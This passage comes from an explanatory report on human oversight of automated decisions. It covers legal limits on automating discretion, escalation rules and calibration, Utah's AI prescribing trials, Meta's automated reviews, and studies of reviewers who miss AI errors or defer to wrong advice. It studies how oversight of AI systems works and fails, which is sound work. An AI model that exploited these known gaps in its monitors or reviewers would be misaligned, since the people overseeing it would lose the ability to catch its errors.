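Bavaria thus relies less on dividing the work correctly and more on supervising it. A lawyer can check compliance with section 35a before a system runs, by reading the statute that confers the power. Under the Bavarian act, the protection depends on the quality of the checks. A check of average results could approve a program that mishandles the case of the carer who stays all night, and the hearing may be the only place where anyone notices. But Bavaria also requires continuing scrutiny of simple rules,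 which can go wrong too, as happened with the swapped dates in the claims office.

Austria has the opposite default. Under its general procedural law, a human must approve an authority's decisions, according to a document from the Austrian Parliament.

### How Australia recognises judgement

Australia has no general statute like section 35a. Parliament has authorised computer decisions one act at a time, and there were 46 such provisions by 2024. The University of Technology Sydney submission *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) complains that these provisions lack consistent safeguards and that many have none.

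The main guide for agencies deciding what to automate is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), updated that March with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. It explains how to recognise discretion in the wording of a statute. The clearest sign is the word "may", as in "the Secretary may". Other signs are a list of options to choose from and broad standards, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or whether something is in the public interest.

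A less obvious sign is a requirement that the decision-maker be satisfied of something. A condition such as "if the applicant is under 18" depends on a fact, while "if the Secretary is satisfied that the applicant cannot support herself" depends on the Secretary's state of mind, and two reasonable Secretaries could differ. The guide similarly distinguishes discretion from fact-finding, because someone exercising discretion decides how much weight each circumstance deserves.

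The Australian idea of discretion is wider than the German one. German courts decide for themselves whether a trader is "reliable" enough to stay in business, so German law doesn't treat that question as discretionary. The Ombudsman's guide does treat the similar question of whether someone is fit and proper as discretionary. In the claims office, section 35a protects the choice to accept a late claim, while the Australian guidance also protects the judgement of reasonable care. The Australian line is closer to the ordinary distinction between rules and judgement.

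It is also less firm, because the guide advises caution instead of prohibiting automation. In 2004 an advisory body, the Administrative Review Council, concluded that automated systems are generally suitable for making only the non-discretionary parts of a decision. According to the guide, the courts still haven't settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, so agencies should get independent external legal advice before automating any. They can use a system to support an official, for example one that sets out the relevant factors and requires her to record her reasons.

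### Fettering discretion

In law, decision-makers "fetter" a discretion when they commit in advance to a rigid rule and stop considering individual cases. Suppose an act says that the Secretary may accept a late application, and her department programs its system to refuse any application more than 60 days late. Someone who applies 61 days late, after two months in a coma, gets the same refusal as someone who forgot. The refusal can be challenged even if 60 days is a sensible limit, because nobody considered whether to accept the application.

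Officials can fail to exercise discretion even without computers, by following a policy manual too strictly. The risk is greater with a program that cannot depart from its criteria. Adding an official doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman's view that a system's outputs are unlawful if the administrator no longer exercises genuine discretion in practice. They also cite the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 finding that a department had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments.

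The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, suggested one solution in its *Instructor Guidance Note* of November 2025. An agency that automates such decisions might need operating procedures listing circumstances in which the usual decision-maker would always, or never, be satisfied. This resembles the German town's guideline about carers and has the same weakness. The procedures save time without removing anyone's judgement if they list only clear cases and a person decides the rest, but they fetter the decision-maker's discretion if they cover every case.

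The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated on 5 March, is shorter and omits both the suggestion and the earlier statement that the risks of automation increase with the amount of human cognition a decision requires. It therefore gives agencies less guidance on automating such decisions safely, though it still lists judgements to watch for, including whether someone has "appropriate qualifications" or has made "reasonable efforts", and mentions that Senate committees look for fettering. Agencies must now consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a provision that lets a computer make decisions.

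### Naming someone responsible

Both versions of the note require legislation to name, by position or title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility for automated decisions. This person could be, for example, the minister, the head of the department or a chief executive. The statute usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own. Both versions also allow legislation to name an organisation with its own legal personality, even though this is not a natural person.

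When the law treats a system's decision as an official's own, the applicant has a decision-maker to challenge, but that official may not have seen the file. If a department's system makes a million decisions a year, the department's Secretary is more like the head of claims than the claims handler. She can explain how the system works and who supervises it, but not why it refused a particular applicant.

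The OPC's November note backed this responsibility with specific measures. The person who arranges for a system should be able to replace its decision with a better one, and should take reasonable steps to ensure that it makes only decisions a person could lawfully make. As good practice, the agency should tell people when a system decided their case, and publish which decisions it automates and how it checks their quality. The March note calls for safeguards but refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the details.

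### Australia's disability scheme

In 2026, Australia's parliament considered a bill that went beyond the guidance. It concerned the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. The Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) called automation "critical" for an agency that has to process claims, assess eligibility and prepare plans for hundreds of thousands of people.

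The bill as introduced let the agency's chief executive use computer programs for actions that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent in Australian law for such an explicit permission. They would generally ban automated discretion, with a narrow exception for decisions that clearly benefit the person.

The bill required the chief executive to write a standard operating procedure for these actions, and the procedure could automate only the objective elements of a decision. If agency staff followed that limit strictly, the bill would be less radical than its opening permission suggests. Brennan and colleagues replied that such a limit should be in the act itself, because parliament would have no power to veto the procedure.

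They also criticised the power to correct mistakes. Only the chief executive could replace a computer's decision. She couldn't delegate the task, and nobody could compel her to consider a request. The chief executive is responsible under this arrangement, but it is almost impossible for her to do the job. If she received 500 requests a week and did nothing else, she would have about five minutes for each.

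Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment* (2026), which summarises the amendments moved in the Senate, lists none on automated decisions.

A general law could still replace this case-by-case approach. A royal commission recommended one in 2023 after investigating Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, proposed a mandatory framework in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced on 7 September 2026. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a report on Chaney's website.

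### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The German and Australian tests both start with the type of decision, but Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts with how the decision was made. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right can cover decisions that apply a simple rule as well as those that require difficult judgement.

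An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. The third exception explains part of section 35a, since the specific legal provision that Germany requires can also serve as the authorisation under Article 22.

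The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states then dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March. At that point the governments and the European Parliament still had to agree on a final text. These negotiations don't cover the Commission's amendments to the AI Act, which sets separate duties for human oversight. Lawmakers split those amendments off to meet an August deadline, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained.

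In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the result, as the word "solely" seems to allow. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that uses statistics to predict whether people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

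The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to tell her.

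Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that one legal commentator accepts the ruling's aim but argues that it could weaken protection. Whether a human took part is an objective question, but how strongly that person relied on a score is uncertain and may be difficult to prove.

Heavy reliance on a score is hard to prove. The bank holds the evidence about how its staff use the score, and the applicant has a right to learn the logic behind it only if the score counts as an automated decision. She may therefore have to prove heavy reliance before she can get the information that would help her prove it. Agreement rates don't settle the question either, because loan officers who follow the score in 97% of cases may be accepting it blindly, or may be examining each file and finding that the score is usually right.

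Still, the older test is certain mainly because it is easy to satisfy. An organisation could pass it by paying someone to click "approve" without really examining the case (a nominal review). The SCHUFA test is harder to apply, but it covers whether anyone considered the applicant's case, which is what matters to her. Courts could make it more predictable by looking at facts that an organisation can record, such as what else the reviewer saw, how much time they had and whether they could change the result.

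Suppose the travel insurer operated in the EU, and a hurried handler signed the system's rejection of the Lisbon claim without opening the police report. Although she formally made the decision, a court following the reasoning in SCHUFA could find that the system made it. The customer could then insist that the insurer have a person examine his claim, unless it had already done so. To show that its handlers make the decisions, the insurer would need records of whether they open the documents and what happens when they disagree with the system.

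## How do organisations decide which cases go to a person?

Where the law lets an organisation decide which cases a person reviews, reviewing all of them is usually too expensive. If the travel insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and a handler's review costs £12, reviewing every claim costs £1.2 million. Most organisations therefore let the AI system finish some cases and escalate others to a person. They can select cases for escalation by type, by how serious a mistake would be, by how confident the system is, or at random. They can also let the people affected ask for a person. Organisations usually combine several of these methods.

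### Sorting by type of case

The simplest method is to list in advance the kinds of cases that go to a person. The insurer might send a handler every claim that involves an injury, suspected fraud or a foreign police report. Staff can explain the list to customers, and the method doesn't rely on the system's assessment of its own work. But a category is only a rough guide to difficulty. Under this list, a handler would have received the Lisbon claim with instructions to read the police report, but she would also have received hundreds of reports dated 25/6, a date that can be read only one way.

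The American Arbitration Association organises arbitrations, in which a private adjudicator decides a dispute instead of a court. Its AI arbitrator takes only construction disputes that have two parties and rest entirely on documents (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that this limit excludes any case that depends on whether a witness is believable.

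The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how a case is decided. The parties submit their claims and evidence, then check that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final decision. Every case therefore reaches a person, and a list of eligible cases determines which ones the AI may work on beforehand.

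Asking the parties to check the summaries is a good idea because they know things the arbitrator doesn't. A builder will notice if the AI has attached his March invoice to the wrong job, while an arbitrator who reads only the file might not.

The American Arbitration Association decides which types of case the AI can handle, and its *AI Arbitration Explained* mentions plans to add more. The AI takes part only if both parties agree, so either party can keep a dispute out. In Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, an official of the association confirms that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision.

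Courts may impose a further limit. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for overreliance on AI. As in the SCHUFA case, such reliance is hard to detect when the award contains no obvious mistakes.

### Stakes, and whether anyone can undo the mistake

A list of case types can leave out how much harm a wrong decision would do. The insurer's £200 limit for automatic payment partly accounts for this, but money is a crude measure of harm. Refusing a £150 claim for replacement insulin could do more harm than refusing a £900 claim for a laptop.

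*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it to a person or an AI agent. Three are especially useful for deciding what to escalate.

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a decision's effects. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. In the claims office, the insurer can correct a wrongly refused laptop claim by paying it a month later, but a late payment can't correct the refusal of an air ambulance to a customer who needed one. An organisation can sometimes make a decision more reversible, for example by holding each refusal for two days so the customer can reply.

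Verifiability depends on how hard and expensive it is to check the result. A handler can check a date in a minute by opening the police report, but checking that a memo on a bank client's wealth is complete could take a day. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automated checks for work that is easy to verify, and either a highly trusted worker or expensive human oversight for work that isn't. This is difficult on a fixed budget, because some of the cases that most need a person also take the longest to review.

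Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference instead of fact. If a company asks an AI agent for a compelling logo, a reviewer can't mark the result as correct or incorrect. Someone has to tell the agent what the company likes, probably several times. For such tasks, a person is more useful during the work than in a final check.

Some AI agents take many steps on a single case, so the organisation must also decide at which steps to involve a person. Li and colleagues recommend a check before any irreversible action and give a formula for spacing the others. If each step has at least a probability p of being right when all the earlier ones were, then the probability that n steps in a row are all right is at least pⁿ. To keep that minimum at 90% or above, an agent can take ten steps between checks if p is 99%, but only two if p is 95%.

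### When is a review worth its cost?

In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel turned these considerations into a calculation by proposing "learning to defer", in which a system learns when to hand a case to a person. In earlier methods, a system passed on a case when it was too unsure, with a fixed penalty for each case it passed on. Madras and his colleagues also took account of how likely the person was to get that case wrong.

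In a simple form, the rule is to escalate a case when

L × (m − h) > c

where L is the cost of a wrong decision, m is the chance that the machine is wrong, h is the chance that the human is wrong, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that the organisation can expect to avoid by giving the case to a person.

Suppose a wrong decision costs an insurer £500 on average, a review costs £12, and handlers wrongly decide 4% of the claims they review. A review saves money on average only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 2.4 percentage points (£12 divided by £500). The insurer should therefore escalate any claim the machine has more than a 6.4% chance of getting wrong.

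When a claim has a 10% chance of machine error, the insurer's expected loss from leaving it to the machine is £50. Review by a handler costs £12 and reduces the expected loss to £20, for a total of £32, so it is worthwhile. At a 5% chance of error, the expected loss without review is £25 and the total with review is still £32, so review is not worthwhile.

The threshold falls as the stakes rise, from 16% if a mistake costs £100 to 4.24% if it costs £5,000. But it never falls below 4%, because escalating a case to someone more likely than the AI to get it wrong makes matters worse however much is at stake. On this rule, high stakes alone are not a reason to involve a person. The formula leaves out other reasons for doing so, such as legitimacy.

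Of the characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues describe, reversibility lowers L and ease of verification lowers c. Subjectivity is harder to fit into the formula, because m and h have no clear meaning when there is no agreed right answer, as with reasonable care.

### If the handler sees the AI's answer first

The rule assumes that the handler decides the claim from scratch. In many offices, she instead sees the machine's answer and decides whether to change it, which can lead to a very different result.

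Suppose handlers correct only a fifth of the machine's errors and never spoil a right answer. The fifth is only an assumption, and the real rate has to come from evidence. A review now prevents an expected loss of £500 × 0.2 × m, or £100 × m, where m is the chance of machine error. This exceeds the £12 cost of a review only when m is above 12%, nearly twice the earlier threshold. On the claim with a 10% chance of machine error, a review costs £12 and reduces the expected loss from £50 to £40, so the insurer loses £2 on average.

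The threshold rises again if handlers sometimes overturn the machine's correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of them, review is worthwhile only above about 16%.

The insurer could instead hide the machine's answer until the handler has reached her own. That would probably take longer, but even if each review cost £20, the threshold would be 8%, provided she still got only 4% of claims wrong. With these figures, a slower, independent review is better value than a quick look at the machine's answer, though an insurer that counted only the minutes spent on each file would conclude the opposite.

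### Why poorly calibrated confidence defeats the rule

To use the rule, the insurer needs to know how likely the system is to be wrong on each claim. It could estimate this from the system's stated confidence. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 97 in every 100 answers it gives with 97% confidence are correct.

If the system decides 1,000 claims with 97% confidence, the insurer escalates none of them, because a 3% error chance is below the 6.4% threshold. But if the system is wrong on 100 of those claims instead of 30, the real error rate is 10%, and the insurer should have escalated them all. It loses £18 per claim on average, or £18,000 in total, even though the figures on its dashboard look fine.

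Underconfidence also costs money. If the system reports a 10% chance of error on claims it gets wrong only 2% of the time, the insurer pays handlers to review them, and the handlers make more mistakes than the system would have.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and that reducing this overconfidence usually takes purpose-built technical work. How much work depends on what is wrong with the scores. If they are too high but still in the right order, the insurer can check a few hundred old decisions at each confidence level and find, for example, that those scored 97% were right only 90% of the time. It can then correct the scores and use the rule.

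This doesn't help if right and wrong answers get the same score. A system that reads 3/4 as 4 March may not detect that the date could also mean 3 April, and so give the misread claim the same score as one dated 25/6, which can only mean 25 June. Lowering the score for both claims would send both to a handler or neither.

Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to recognise when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous in its context, and to ask a person about it. For ambiguous dates, the insurer can use a short program instead. It can find every date that still makes sense with the day and month swapped, and escalate the claim if the swap would change the result. It would send the Lisbon claim to a handler.

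No such fix exists when the file lacks the necessary information. Li and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads only a system's own record can't always be right if two different situations can leave the same record. Suppose one customer sends a genuine police report and another sends a forgery that looks identical in a scan. The system has to give both the same score, and a second AI that reads the same scans has the same problem. To tell the two apart, someone has to contact the police in Lisbon.

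An organisation can avoid relying on a model's self-assessment by training a separate risk score. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes to Meta's software can skip the usual human review. RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them and applies eligibility rules. The changes then go through fixed checks, the risk score, an AI review and a final round of automatic validation.

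Meta relaxed the risk-score cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 50th, which raised the approval rate to 60.31%. RADAR-reviewed changes were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. This is encouraging, but RADAR is meant to select the safer changes, so they should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. The comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining problems a person would have caught.

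Another advantage of a percentile threshold is that only the order of the scores has to be right. But it doesn't take cost into account, so the 50th percentile might be far below the point where human review is worth its cost, or well above it. Meta was also short of reviewers. The number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, and the share that received a timely review had fallen. An organisation with too few reviewers may have good reason to raise its threshold, but it should then expect some mistakes that would have been worth paying a reviewer to prevent.

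### Random samples and appeals

Every method that looks for suspicious cases can miss confidently wrong answers, because they don't look suspicious. A random sample can find them. If handlers reopen a random 100 of every 1,000 claims that the system settled alone, the insurer learns how often the system is wrong at each level of confidence and can use this to correct the confidence scores.

Checking a sample of decisions works much better for measuring errors than for correcting mistakes for individual customers, because a 10% sample will find only about a tenth of the mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only five are wrong, the chance is about 41%, so a rare but serious fault can go unnoticed for months.

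An appeal uses knowledge the insurer doesn't have. The Lisbon customer knows the theft happened in April, and he has a strong reason to point it out. Appeals also add no work on claims nobody disputes. However, customers rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received, so the insurer learns almost nothing about those errors from appeals. A low number of appeals can mean the decisions are good or that customers can't find the form.

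Appeals also affect the escalation rule, because a mistake that a customer can easily get corrected does less harm, and a lower L justifies fewer reviews beforehand. An organisation that cuts those reviews because people can appeal needs to make sure that appeals work.

The social media company Meta relies partly on appeals to enforce its rules about what users may post. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But Meta employees told the Guardian that AI systems remove posts wrongly and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against prohibited content, and that users can appeal. Both accounts could be true, but fewer mistakes would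 not be an improvement if each one did much more damage because nobody corrected it.

### Utah loosens review in stages

Utah uses most of these methods in its trials of AI prescribing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily adjust or waive a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the profession also signs the agreement. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm, or harm that is harder to undo. It has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing trial so far.

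In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a trial in which an AI app issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before it reaches the patient.
- In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
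- In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved an escalation or a side effect.

Under fixed rules that apply throughout, the app can prescribe only certain topical treatments and must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Patients can also ask for a physician at any time. The state writes its agreements so that escalation counts as the system working correctly and a company gains nothing by escalating less.

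To move up a stage, the app needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events. Meeting these targets is weaker evidence than it sounds. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without serious harm, the upper limit is about 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for acne cream, which rarely does serious harm, but it would be far too little for a heart drug. Agreement also isn't the same as accuracy, especially when the physicians are reviewing a prescription that the AI has already written.

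The targets vary between trials. Legion Health's AI handles prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the AI's first 250 requests, which physicians review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. One possible reason for setting a higher target for renewals than for new prescriptions is that a renewal is usually a yes-or-no question, while two good physicians might choose different acne creams.

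The state also tightened the terms for a third company, Doctronic. Its AI originally qualified for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines before that group qualifies. Under the original rule, most of the 250 could have been for one common drug, leaving very little evidence of how the AI handled the others.

A company can propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them. The company also needs the state's written approval to reach the next stage, and the state can end a trial at any time. A severe adverse event or critical failure sends every case back to a physician, with no new agreement needed.

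Utah's doctors had less influence at first. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and recommended suspending the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before the state approves them, so its members can influence which cases go to a person but don't control the decision.

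### Meta lets product teams ask for a person

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and safety risks in new products. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before a product team could launch it to billions of users. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements.

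Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Rob Sherman, a senior privacy executive, disputed this description in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". By his account, people write the rules, the system applies them, and anything the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a decision. Even if people wrote every rule, something still has to determine which rules apply to a new product.

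It is hard to decide in advance which novel risks should go to a person. A list of case types can contain only the types people thought of when they wrote it, and a questionnaire depends on what the product team notices. Suppose a team adds a feature that lets strangers work out where a teenager goes to school. If nobody on the team has thought of that use, their answers may not lead the system to flag the feature.

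The product team can ask for a manual review, but it has reasons not to. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. Meta does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch, and asking for a review may delay a launch. Utah, by contrast, tries to remove the reward for escalating less. Meta's audits of the automated decisions could reveal teams that should have asked for a review, though an audit after launch may come too late for the first users.

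*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026), by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes a larger role for people. AI does a first pass in most cases, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. Protti's stated goal is still to make manual processes the fallback.

Meta's management set this boundary and can move it, while product teams have much of the control over individual projects. Outsiders have some influence. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required privacy reviews. An internal announcement said Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and user data in the EU.

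### Boundaries without an owner

An employee can change which cases an AI agent sends to a person by typing an instruction into its prompt, such as "send me anything over £500 or anything that looks odd". No manager has to approve the change. When an organisation's rules migrate into instructions like this, they have no formal owner, version history or test record, and nobody compares them with official policy. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "rule debt" for the accumulating work of finding these rules and sorting them out.

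Suppose a colleague raises the £500 limit to £1,000 during a busy August and forgets to change it back. The escalation formula may have supported the original limit, but the agent now settles claims that the insurer meant a handler to see. The head of claims is still responsible for those decisions, and she may not find out about the change until a customer complains.

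## Do human reviewers catch the AI system's mistakes?

In the escalation arithmetic, a handler who sees the system's answer first is assumed to correct a fifth of its errors. Experiments have found different rates. In one, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden faults in code from an AI agent. In another, radiologists who received wrong advice about a mammogram still rated it correctly 20% to 46% of the time, depending on their experience. In some experiments, reviewers also introduced errors by rejecting correct answers.

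### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias means accepting a system's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that researchers first described the bias in aviation. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system raised no alert. A handler who signs the rejection of the Lisbon claim makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a forged receipt because the system didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

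Agreeing with a system that is usually right can be sensible. Suppose the system reads ambiguous dates correctly 98% of the time, a hurried handler does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about whether 3/4 means March or April, the system will be right 72% of the time, so a handler who knows nothing else should accept its reading. But if the police report shows that the theft happened on Good Friday, which never falls on 4 March, she has evidence that the date is in April, and accepting the system's March date would be automation bias.

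As with the loan officers who follow a credit score, a count of how often people agree with a system can't separate the two. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, nevertheless used agreement with the AI to measure automation bias. Researchers learn more by deliberately giving some people wrong advice and comparing them with people who got none, or by recording each person's answer before and after the advice appears.

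Both methods need a known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the company that built a system and the company using it may disagree about what a fair shortlist is. That makes it hard to show that the system misled the reviewer, and the article suggests that expert testimony may be the only workable proof for now. For the same reason, an insurer can't count how often the system misleads its handlers about reasonable care, though it can count how often they miss a swapped date.

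### Doctors and wrong advice

In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

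The comparison is between right and wrong advice, so part of that drop may come from losing helpful advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that compared wrong advice with no advice. Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were on their own, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

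*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often pathology experts changed their judgements after seeing an AI's advice. The experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw the AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, so on this threshold the advice did slightly more harm than good. The study reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments where the advice was correct, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, it appeared to make their estimates less accurate.

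*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, which one group did in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the physicians had access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, later trials have found modest improvements, and training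 doctors to use AI may increase them.

Reviewers accept some of the system's wrong answers and reject some of its right ones, so telling them to trust it less could make them reject more right answers. They need to be able to tell which answers are right.

### Checks that miss the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people overseeing an AI agent decide what to examine in its finished work. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the check. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

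Participants easily spotted the visible failures. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, even though they did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases.

In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The 43 missed defects fall into five groups:

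| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 28 of the 43 cases, the participant had made extra checks that produced no evidence of the defect, so more checking of the same kind would probably not have helped.

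Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide, but only when compared with their usual ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught.

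Visible activity was also a misleading sign of how well people reviewed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't. They also spent more of the time on the successful tasks not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A manager who counted keystrokes could therefore have underrated the best reviewers. An insurer might have the same problem if it kept logs to show that its handlers really decide claims. A log can show that a handler opened the police report, but not that she compared the date with anything.

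More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Knowing the subject seems to matter more to an overseer than being used to the tool.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. In the next three, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but were better at recognising the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (from just six people) when a correct piece of code came in between.

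The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The code was also faulty in four of the six tasks, which should make people more suspicious than they would be at work. But one participant admitted to trying less hard because nothing important was at stake.

### A biased adviser

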